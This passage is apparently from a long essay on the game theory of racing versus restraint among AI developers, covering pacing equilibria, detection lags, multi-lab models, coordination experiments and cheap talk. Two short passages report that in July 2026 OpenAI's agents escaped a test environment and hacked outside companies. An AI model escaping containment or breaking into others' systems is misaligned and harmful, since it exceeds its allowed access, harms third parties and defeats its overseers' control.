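Nobody knows the true values of *d*₁ and *d*₂, so developers have to act on their own estimates. Two companies with the same products and revenues can face different games if one thinks racing is much more dangerous than the other does.

It is unclear from public statements which game the companies' leaders think they are playing. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". In the worked example, a 10 percent risk would leave the game a prisoner's dilemma, but it would be enough to change the game for someone who thinks a disaster is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. These are also estimates of the overall danger, whereas the decision depends on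 how much danger a company would add by racing while the others held back. A company may well think its own work is safer than its rivals'. If each of two developers puts the risk from its own project at 10 percent and the risk from the other's at 30 percent, both will race, although each considers the other's project dangerous enough to justify restraint.

One optimist can be enough to cause a race. Suppose A believes the risk is 10 percent if one side races and 20 percent if both do, while B believes these risks are 30 and 50 percent. A will race whatever B does. If B knows this, it will race too, because it expects a payoff of 3 from racing and only 1.4 from holding back. If B instead believes the risks are 30 and 80 percent, it will hold back and let A race alone. Dasdan proves the general point, that one player can be enough, with a two-player game in which only that player always gains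 by defecting, yet joint defection is the only equilibrium.

Developers who agree about the risks may still race if they aren't sure that they agree. Suppose both developers believe the risks are 30 and 50 percent, but B doesn't know what A believes. If B thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that A is an optimist who will race regardless, B can't be 89 percent confident that A will hold back, so B should race. A has to take B's doubt into account even if it is mistaken, and may race as well. A conspicuous limit wouldn't remove this doubt, because an optimist could publicly endorse the limit while intending to exceed it.

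In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries with identical beliefs about the risks of AGI and the advantage of developing it first. They find that cooperation becomes more stable if the perceived downsides outweigh that advantage, but they expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the global risks.

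People may respond less to risk than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but added to the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Among 338 participants, raising it from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference to how often people chose unsafe development. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The researchers looked for the last two patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, and each player's risk was private, so nobody had to fear a disaster caused by the other. Still,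 the results suggest that convincing developers of the danger may not be enough if they can see a rival pulling ahead.

A public incident could change beliefs about risk and show each developer that the others have seen the same evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Altman later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and Axios reported that the company had paused its model training because of the incident.

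## When would rival developers hold back without being forced?

In most of the games so far, each developer chooses once between racing and holding back. Real developers can change speed at any time and respond to their rivals. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study this situation in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), asking when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

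### A race against a safety threshold

Each developer chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds, so racing for one unit of time adds 1 to its capability. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The threshold represents progress that the developers don't control, such as AI safety research or the preparedness of institutions.

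Only the more capable developer, the leader, affects the risk of disaster. A disaster can happen at any moment, but only while the leader is above the threshold. The rate of disaster, called the hazard, may be higher the further the leader is above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits.

Until then, each developer earns profits at the rate exp(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability). Because *α* is larger than *β*, both earn more when they advance together. In the paper's main example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *g* is 0.5 and the discount rate *r* is 3. With these values, a developer that raises its capability by 0.1 increases its own profits by 22 percent and cuts its rival's by about 10 percent.

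By a standard formula, an income that starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate is worth 1/(discount rate − growth rate) today. Suppose the discount rate is 3 and the developers are level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If both pace along it, their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) = 0.5, and each developer's position is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40. If both race, profits grow at *α* − *β* = 1, but the hazard adds to the discount rate. With a constant hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345.

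In the paper's example, the hazard starts at zero and rises with distance above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give joint racing from the threshold the same value. It is an average of the hazards during the race, weighted toward the periods that contribute most to the value of the developers' profits. In the example it is 0.9, so the values of 0.40 and 0.345 still apply.

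### Three regimes

Which equilibria exist depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | below 0.5 | racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | above 1 | pacing only |

The cutoffs differ because slowing down together costs each developer less than slowing down alone. A racing developer advances 1 − *g* faster than a pacing one. When both slow down, each loses *α* times that difference in profit growth but gets back *β* times it because its rival is slower too. The net cost is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), or 0.5. A developer that slows down alone gets nothing back, so its cost is (1 − *g*)*α*, or 1. An effective hazard of 0.9 is high enough to justify slowing down together but not alone.

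In the lowest regime, both developers would rather race together than pace together, because the danger is too small to justify the lost growth. This regime is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma. Racing may still be the wrong choice for society, since the model counts only the developers' profits.

In the paper's example of the middle regime, the leader is on the threshold at a capability of 0.20 and the follower is at 0.10. If the leader paces while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 time units. The leader's profits stay flat during that time and are worth 0.150 in total. Discounting reduces the value of the leader's position after that to 0.549 of its full amount.

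| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| The leader races at once | 0.3448 |
| The leader paces, and the follower keeps racing after catching up | 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.345 = 0.3396 |
| The leader paces, and the follower then paces too | 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.40 = 0.370 |

Whether the leader should slow down therefore depends on how likely it thinks the follower is to slow down too. The leader loses about 0.005 if the follower keeps racing and gains 0.025 if the follower slows down, so it should slow down if it thinks the follower has more than about a 17 percent chance of doing the same. The loss is small because the leader can start racing again as soon as it sees that the follower hasn't slowed down.

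### Where a focal point has work to do

In the middle regime, the model doesn't predict whether the developers will race or pace, so a focal point could determine which they do. A focal point can't help in the lowest regime, where joint pacing isn't an equilibrium.

Statements by two company leaders suggest they don't think they are in the lowest regime. *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes an exchange at Davos in January 2026. The question to Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was whether he would call for a pause if all his rivals were certain to join it. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic added, "I would prefer that." If they meant it, they prefer joint restraint to a joint race, though each company might still gain by cheating.

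Developers could also take turns racing above the threshold instead of pacing along it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that both can earn more this way if they care enough about future growth, which means that the discount rate plus the hazard must be below *α*. That condition does not hold in the worked example. Taking turns is dangerous, so the arrangement that is best for the companies may not be the safest one.

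### The threat that keeps both pacing

Suppose the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. Two developers can then sustain pacing with a grim trigger, a strategy in which each paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever once either stops. Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent joint pacing from the threshold is possible if and only if, at every point along the way, it is worth at least as much to each developer as joint racing. In the example, joint pacing is worth 0.40 and joint racing 0.345, so the condition holds.

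The threat is credible because joint racing is itself an equilibrium. If a developer expects its rival to race forever, its best reply is to race too. No harsher punishment is available, because a developer can always race and its rival can't go faster than full speed, so the developer can always get at least what it would from joint racing. But the trigger doesn't distinguish a deliberate breach from a mistake.

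### Safety progress and patience

Faster safety progress favours pacing. It lowers the risk of racing somewhat, but it also lets pacing developers move faster, and under the paper's assumptions the second effect is at least as large. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas give the following:

| Speed of safety progress (*g*) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.90 | racing only |
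| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | racing and pacing |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | pacing only |

Besides reducing the danger directly, spending on safety research could therefore reduce what rivals give up by holding back to a level they would accept. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises slowly enough, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the developers can advance.

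Patience favors restraint if the hazard rises during a race, because a patient developer gives more weight to the dangerous later stages. In the paper's example, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 would raise the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.12, and joint racing would stop being an equilibrium. Raising the discount rate to 8 would lower the effective hazard to about 0.41, and racing would be the only equilibrium. A company that urgently needs revenue is therefore a poor candidate for voluntary restraint. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect which equilibria exist.

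### Starting late or far ahead

Those results assume that the developers are at the threshold. If they are already above it, a pause leaves them exposed until safety catches up, because the models they have already built remain dangerous. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that two developers who are level with each other should wait only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 time units, roughly the time their profits would take to grow by 13 percent if they raced.

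If developers are further past the threshold, they do better by racing on, even if they could agree on a common speed. A shared limit that would have worked earlier can come too late. This assumes the danger comes from existing models. If most of it came from building new ones, pausing would remove that danger at once.

Developers are also more likely to hold back when they are close together, because pacing lets the follower catch up and the leader has to give up its advantage. In the same example, a leader on the threshold will pace only if its lead is below about 0.29, which means earning no more than about 2.4 times as much as its rival. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a leader takes more risks when it sees a rival close behind, because nobody in that model can reward restraint by slowing down later.

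### How long can a breach stay hidden?

In the setup so far, each developer sees the other's capability immediately. In practice, companies develop models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. A rival learns of a new capability only when its developer deploys it, which is also when the capability begins to earn profits and create risk.

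A developer that secretly starts racing gains ground on its rival for *L* time units. The rival then notices and races too, but the cheater keeps a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Whether pacing can last depends on how the value of cheating, *B*(*L*), compares with 0.40, the value of pacing.

The calculation is simplest with a constant hazard of 0.9. Before the rival responds, the cheater's own progress adds 2 to its profit growth and the rival's slower progress subtracts 0.5, leaving 1.5. Subtracting this from the discount rate and adding the hazard gives 3 − 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4. After the rival responds, profits grow at only 1, and the same sum gives 2.9. The value of cheating is then

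*B*(*L*) = 1/2.4 − e^(−2.4*L*) × (1/2.4 − 1/2.9).

With no lag, this is 1/2.9, or 0.345, the value of joint racing. If the rival never responded, it would be 1/2.4, or 0.417, which is more than pacing is worth. Developers in this example thus keep pacing only because they expect a breach to start a race. Setting *B*(*L*) equal to 0.40 gives

e^(−2.4*L*) = (0.4167 − 0.4000)/(0.4167 − 0.3448) = 0.232,

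so *L* = −ln(0.232)/2.4, or about 0.61 time units. At that point, cheating would bring a lead of about 0.30 and profits 2.5 times as high as the rival's.

The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the hazard:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 1 or more | any lag |

These figures are not estimates for real companies. The unit of time has no fixed length, and the example's discount rate of 3 equals 30 percent a year only if one unit is ten years.

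If, for illustration, the lag is 0.7 and the hazard is 0.9, both developers would still prefer joint pacing, but each would gain by cheating. This is effectively a prisoner's dilemma, and a conspicuous limit won't help unless the developers can also detect breaches sooner. Anything that reveals internal progress, such as an outside evaluator working inside each company, could turn the problem back into one of coordination.

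A lag also affects the highest regime. With any lag, joint racing from level positions is a Nash equilibrium however high the hazard is. A developer that slows down alone can't reduce the danger, because its racing rival sets the frontier. A focal point could therefore be useful even when the risk is very high. (Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement than the one behind the three regimes, which also demands that each developer's plan be optimal in positions that the developers never reach.)

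The model probably understates the danger of secrecy in one respect, because it assumes that an AI system poses no risk before deployment. But the OpenAI agents that broke out in July 2026 were in a test environment.

### Does faster detection always help?

*Racing to Ruin*, published a month earlier, instead assumes that each developer decides when to stop for good, and that the danger comes from development itself, so it ends once everyone has stopped. Two developers don't need a focal point to avoid racing forever if each immediately sees when the other stops and knows that the other is rational. Beyond a certain capability, each developer knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. Every equilibrium therefore ends the race at or before that point, and the argument extends to more than two developers.

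This reasoning fails when detection is slow, because a developer that stops first falls behind until its rival notices that it has stopped. In the paper's numerical example, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if detection takes more than 15 time units on average.

Doubt about the rival does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each developer might be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If detection takes 2 time units on average, the formulas for the same example give three zones:

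- If each developer is less than about 9 percent confident that the other is rational, both race forever in every equilibrium.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, racing forever and stopping immediately are both equilibria.
- Above 17 percent, two rational developers may still race forever, but the probability of this has an upper limit. At 50 percent confidence, the limit is about 4 percent.

Faster detection here encourages a developer to stop first, because its rival will respond sooner. But it also means a developer loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops. At about 8 percent confidence, cutting the average delay from 3 time units to 1 eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Cutting it further, to half a unit, makes stopping first worthwhile. In this example, the problem arises only when confidence is below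 about 12 percent, so it is a reason to build trust alongside monitoring rather than to avoid monitoring.

### More than two developers

Both of these papers concentrate on two companies, but the AI race has more. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several labs that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a disaster at any one of them ruins them all. Gan sets the model's parameters so that three competing labs spend half their computing power on research, in line with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Changing the number of labs then gives these results:

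| Labs | Share spent on research | Time to reach AI that outperforms top experts | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

An extra lab makes the others race harder for two reasons. Each lab is responsible for a smaller part of the total danger, so it worries less about the risk it adds. Each lab also has one more rival from which it could take the prize. The first reason depends on the total danger staying the same when more labs work at a given pace. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may race less as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

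In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would fail because each lab would gain by speeding up again. The labs choose their research shares only once, so none can threaten to race if another does. Whether real developers would behave this way, or keep pacing as in the two-developer result, depends mainly on whether they can detect a breach and respond in time. With more companies, there are more to watch, and under the grim trigger any one of them could restart the race for everybody.

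Gan also describes a way to remove the incentive to race without imposing a limit. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs publish late and leave much out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing the industry's resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. But in their model, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course. In Gan's model, when there are three labs, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing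 down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without winning it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up.

### What the developers would have to agree on

The pacing equilibrium relies on a threshold that both developers can see. Nobody can currently measure when capabilities have outrun safety, and two companies could disagree about it in good faith. If one believed it was pacing while the other saw a breach, a grim trigger would start a race that neither wanted. A conspicuous limit could substitute for the threshold as well as coordinate expectations. A rough limit that both sides can check may work better for this than an accurate one that they can't.

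The model also treats the speed of safety progress as fixed. Frontier developers do much of the safety research themselves, so they could use a slowdown to make faster progress on safety, which would make restraint more attractive than it is in the model. A developer would find restraint less attractive, however, if it expected its rival to use the time for secret capability work.

Disagreement about the hazard is as harmful here as in the one-shot games, because the threat of a race won't deter a developer that thinks joint racing is better for both. A newcomer could also race past two incumbents that are pacing at half speed and set the frontier itself, after which their restraint would no longer reduce the danger. The existing follower has a reason to slow down when it catches up, because it has profits to protect, but a newcomer with little to lose may not.

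Finally, the developers in the model care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to everyone else. Other motives, such as a desire to be first for its own sake, could make it harder. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han also suggests that people don't always respond to danger as a calculating company would.

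## Why do groups miss the outcome that everyone prefers?

Developers may race even if joint restraint is an equilibrium that they all prefer. Each will hold back only if it is confident enough that all the others will too, and in a larger group it has more rivals to doubt.

### One straggler is enough

The best-known evidence on group size comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own effort. Some of the resulting payoffs were:

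| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

If everyone chooses the same effort, nobody gains by changing alone, so the game has seven such equilibria. Everyone earns most in the one at 7. The students played several rounds, and after each one the experimenters announced the lowest effort. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, summarizes what happened:

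| Version of the game | Result |
|---|---|
| Large group | 72% reached the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
| Large group, own effort free | 96% reached the highest effort by round 5 |
| Large group, own effort costly again | 84% reached the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
| Pairs with a fixed partner | 90% reached the highest effort within 7 rounds |
| Pairs with a new partner each round | no clear trend |

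An extra unit of effort costs a player 10 cents and brings in 20 cents if everyone else puts in at least as much effort. It is therefore worthwhile only if the player is more than 50 percent sure that they all will. In a pair, that confidence is needed in only one partner, but in a group of 15 whose members choose independently, the player must be about 95 percent sure of each of the other 14. First-round choices in the large groups varied widely, so nobody had good grounds for that much confidence.

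The rounds with free effort suggest that practice may not build trust. Nearly everyone was choosing 7 by the end of those rounds, but most fell to 1 soon after effort became costly again. Likewise, AI developers that keep to a limit while it doesn't hold them back may learn little about what their rivals will do once it does.

### How much trust do *n* developers need?

The same reasoning applies to the earlier stag hunt between developers, in which joint restraint pays 10, racing alone 7, joint racing 4 and holding back alone 0. Suppose there are *n* developers and a single racer spoils restraint for everybody. A developer should then hold back only if the probability that all *n* − 1 others will do so is above 4/7. If they choose independently and each holds back with probability *p*, the condition is

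*p*^(*n* − 1) > 4/7, that is, *p* > (4/7)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

| Developers | Trust needed in each rival | Chance that all rivals hold back if each is 90% likely to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 90% |
| 3 | 76% | 81% |
| 5 | 87% | 66% |
| 10 | 94% | 39% |

If each rival is 90 percent likely to hold back, a developer does better to hold back too in a group of five, but not in a group of ten.

If, instead of choosing independently, the developers either all followed or all ignored the same signal, each would need to be only 57 percent sure that the signal would work, however many developers there were. A conspicuous limit can therefore help by linking the developers' choices, even if it doesn't make any single rival more trustworthy.

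The calculation also assumes that one racer is enough to spoil the outcome for everyone. In a second set of experiments by van Huyck and colleagues, players' earnings depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Groups of nine settled at their first-round median. If restraint by most developers were enough, the first few choices might likewise set the pattern for a long time. But Devetag and Ortmann, in *When and Why?*, point out that the median game also had harsher penalties for being far from the rest of the group, so the change from lowest to median may not fully explain the difference in results.

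Devetag and Ortmann reviewed the experiments that followed and concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Other researchers reproduced the collapse in groups of 6 to 14, but they also found ways to prevent or reduce it. Groups did better when the best outcome paid more, and when 101 effort levels and more rounds let players raise their effort gradually at little risk. Small groups could keep up a high effort as they grew if newcomers joined slowly and knew the group's history. Communication often helped too. The original experiment therefore probably exaggerates how hard it is for AI companies to coordinate.

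### When messages don't settle the matter

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that two players can also fail to coordinate because of a tiny doubt about what the other knows. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, Lizzi and Joanna each choose A or B. Conditions favour A with 51 percent probability, in which case both should choose A. Otherwise, conditions favour B. Each player then gets 2 if both choose B, a player who chooses A gets 0, and a player who chooses B alone loses 4. Choosing B therefore makes sense only if a player is more than two-thirds sure that the other will choose it too.

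Only Lizzi learns which conditions hold. If they favour B, her computer sends a message to Joanna's. Joanna's computer automatically confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Suppose each message has a 1 percent chance of failing. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent and then chooses.

1. If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, she knows that conditions favour A, so she chooses A.
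2. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either conditions favour A or Lizzi's first message failed. The failure is about a hundred times less likely, so Joanna chooses A.
3. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message, she knows that conditions favour B but has received no reply. Either her message failed or Joanna's reply did. It is slightly more likely that her own message failed, since Joanna's computer could reply only if the message arrived. If it failed, Joanna chooses A. Lizzi is therefore less than 50 percent sure that Joanna will choose B, so she chooses A.
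4. If Joanna's computer has sent one message, she has the same doubt about whether it arrived. If it didn't, Lizzi is in the position described in step 3 and chooses A. So Joanna chooses A too.

The same argument works for any number of messages. After fifty messages each, both players know that conditions favour B, both know that the other knows, and so on through many more layers. They still choose A in the only equilibrium.

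This reasoning holds only if each player needs more than 50 percent confidence. Developers who need 57 percent could miss the outcome they all prefer in the same way, but those who need only 44 percent could still reach it, because a player waiting for a reply is still almost 50 percent sure that the last message arrived.

Real people are unlikely to follow the argument through fifty messages. In the guessing games that Crawford described, few players seemed to reason beyond the second level, and people who stop there might well choose B after a long exchange. But *Faulty Communication* extends the result from computers that confirm each other's messages to settings with more realistic timing, and to larger groups that meet publicly but never all together. Separate meetings between AI companies could therefore leave doubts that a single meeting of all of them would remove.

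### When developers have slightly different estimates

Developers also form their own estimates of the danger, and small differences between those estimates can have a similar effect. Economists use the term "global game" for a game in which each player sees the payoffs with a slight, private error.

Let *x* measure how dangerous racing is. Compared with racing, holding back improves a developer's payoff by *x* if its rival also holds back, and by *x* − 1 if its rival races. Whatever the rival does, racing is better if *x* is below 0 and holding back is better if *x* is above 1. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the game is a stag hunt, which has two equilibria when both developers know *x* exactly.

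Now suppose each developer has only an estimate of *x* and thinks that its rival's is equally likely to be higher or lower. A developer whose estimate is below 0 races. If its estimate is exactly 0, there is a 50 percent chance that its rival's is lower and that the rival will race. Holding back would then bring at most −0.5 on average, so this developer races too. So does a developer whose estimate is slightly above 0 and, once both know this, one whose estimate is slightly higher still. Repeating this step shows that developers with estimates below 0.5 race. Working down from 1 in the same way shows that those with estimates above 0.5 hold back. This leaves only one equilibrium, even if the errors in the estimates are tiny.

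At the cutoff of 0.5, holding back becomes risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for a developer that gives its rival a fifty-fifty chance of racing. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global games and equilibrium selection*, proved a general version of this result for two players with two options each. As the errors shrink towards zero, the players must choose the risk-dominant option. For each option, the argument requires some chance, however small, that it is best regardless of what the other player does, because the chain of reasoning starts from those cases.

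This threatens the idea of a focal point, since a conspicuous limit can't help developers choose between equilibria if only one remains. In the earlier example, each racing project has the same, independent chance of causing a disaster. Joint restraint becomes an equilibrium when that chance exceeds 29 percent, but becomes risk-dominant only at about 37 percent. Between these figures, two developers who knew the exact risk could both hold back, but the theory predicts that they would race if they had slightly different private estimates.

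Adding developers makes restraint harder here too. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, show that when all players face the same two options, each chooses as if every possible number of restrained rivals, from none to all, were equally likely. One of five developers would then act as if there were a 20 percent chance that all four rivals would hold back, far below the 57 percent it needs. The prediction is less firm for more complicated games. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2003) extends the theory to any number of players and options, but finds that the outcome may depend on fine details of the errors.

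The theory also assumes that the estimates are private. If all the developers trusted one published estimate of the risk, none would worry that a rival had seen a lower figure, and both equilibria could exist again.

People do not always choose the risk-dominant option either. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio in which players in groups of eight played 75 stag hunts with varying payoffs. In the games where the safe option was risk-dominant, players still chose the option that could give both players more 65 percent of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90 percent of the time in the last ten. The players knew they would stay in the same group, and in about half of the rounds the better outcome was also the risk-dominant one, which may have helped them build trust.

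### What if nobody knows where the danger begins?

Developers may agree that some level of capability is dangerous without knowing what that level is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied a similar problem with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for their group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group bought. If the group bought too few, a catastrophe cost each member €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges.

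When everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips, 8 of 10 groups bought enough. In each of the two groups that failed, one person had given far less than they pledged. All 10 groups bought enough when they knew how many chips they needed but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

But when the number of chips needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, students in 16 of 20 groups bought so few that catastrophe was certain, and in the other four groups it was at least 80 percent likely. They had pledged slightly more than the students who knew the threshold, but gave only about half as much.

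When a group doesn't know how many chips it needs, withdrawing one adds little to the risk of falling short. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and has bought 150, withdrawing one saves its buyer €0.95, after subtracting the lost €0.05 payment, but costs them €15 because the group falls short. If every threshold from 100 to 200 is equally likely, withdrawing a chip raises that risk by only one percentage point, an average loss of €0.15. The buyer therefore gains by withdrawing it, even though the group would do best by buying all 200.

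For a range of width *R*, one chip changes the risk by 1/*R*, so buying it is worthwhile only if

15/*R* ≥ 0.95, that is, if *R* is no more than 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction by comparing ranges of different widths, with ten groups for each:

| Chips needed | What the groups achieved | Players who kept their pledges |
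|---|---|---|
| 150 | eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | one had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

Cooperation was much lower with a range of 20 chips than with a range of 10, and the predicted limit lies between the two. Even so, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

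The students didn't know that the experiment was about climate change, and Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that the results also apply to problems such as overfishing and antibiotic resistance. The results may apply to AI as well. Competing developers could each calculate that going slightly past a limit that looked safe would bring a definite commercial gain and, at most, a small increase in risk.

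However, cooperation can remain an equilibrium under more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. If catastrophe had cost each student €150 instead of €15, the formula would allow a range of 158 chips, and cooperation would have been an equilibrium even when the threshold could fall anywhere from 100 to 200. A developer that expects to lose far more in a catastrophe than it could gain by racing might therefore hold back despite great uncertainty.

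Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible can also favour restraint. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states have more reason to pause when they are moderately unsure, because neither can count on winning by racing.

The students made one final choice, but developers can advance in steps and watch for signs of danger. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that such signs may never appear or come too late to be much use. Developers can also respond to each other's breaches, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

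A definite limit, set well below the level that any developer considers dangerous, could replace the unknown threshold. A student who left the group one chip short of a known threshold lost €15, but a developer that slightly exceeded this limit would probably cause no disaster, so the prospect of its rivals' response would have to deter it.

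## How can rivals move together from racing to holding back?

Developers stuck in a race that none of them wants could try to change one another's expectations by making promises, declaring their concerns publicly, signing mutually conditional pledges, or slowing down first.

### When is a costless promise credible?

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and doesn't bind the sender. Everyone ignoring such messages is always an equilibrium, but Farrell and Rabin argue in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that people who share a language rarely ignore them. Listeners start from what a promise usually means, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

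Farrell and Rabin look for two properties in a credible promise. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'm going to Luigi's" has both properties when two people want to have dinner together, but "I will cooperate" has neither in a prisoner's dilemma.

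In the stag hunt between two developers, each gets 10 if both hold back and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 7 and the other gets 0. If A promises to hold back and B believes it, A gets 10 by keeping the promise and only 7 by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing. But even if A intends to race, it wants B to hold back, because it then gets 7 instead of 4. A would make the same promise either way, so B learns nothing from it. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). The objection doesn't apply to the hunters in Skyrms's version, where someone hunting hare gets 3 whatever the other does and so has no reason to lie.

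A penalty for lying could make the developers' promises credible. If a developer that breaks a promise loses *c* in staff, customers or reputation, a successful lie brings it 7 − *c*, compared with 4 for saying nothing. When *c* is more than 3, a developer that intends to race does better by saying nothing.

### What happens when people make promises?

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, used a stag hunt in which the safe choice always earned 800, while cooperating earned 1,000 if both players did it and nothing otherwise. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, reports that almost no pairs cooperated without messages. The share of pairs that cooperated rose to 53 percent when one player could announce a choice and to 90 percent when both could. Crawford thinks the messages reassured players who already knew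 which outcome was better.

In that game, a player who chose the safe option had nothing to gain by deceiving the other. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared it with a version in which the safe choice paid 900 if the other player cooperated and 700 otherwise, so each player wanted the other to cooperate. Each of their 160 subjects played one version, either with or without messages from both players.

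| | Safe choice always pays 800 | Safe choice pays 700 or 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both cooperated, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Players who cooperated after both promised to | over 96% | under 50% |

People made similar promises in both games, but in the second they usually broke them, much as Aumann's argument suggests.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found the opposite. The experiments again used stag hunts in which everyone wants their partner to cooperate, and one player in each pair sent the other a written message.

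| Game | Senders who promised to cooperate | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 2% |

Players needed to be between 67 and 88 percent confident that their partner would cooperate, depending on the payoffs, to justify cooperating themselves. The developers in the example need only 57 percent confidence. But talk was almost useless in the prisoner's dilemma, where senders kept only 7 of 71 promises to cooperate.

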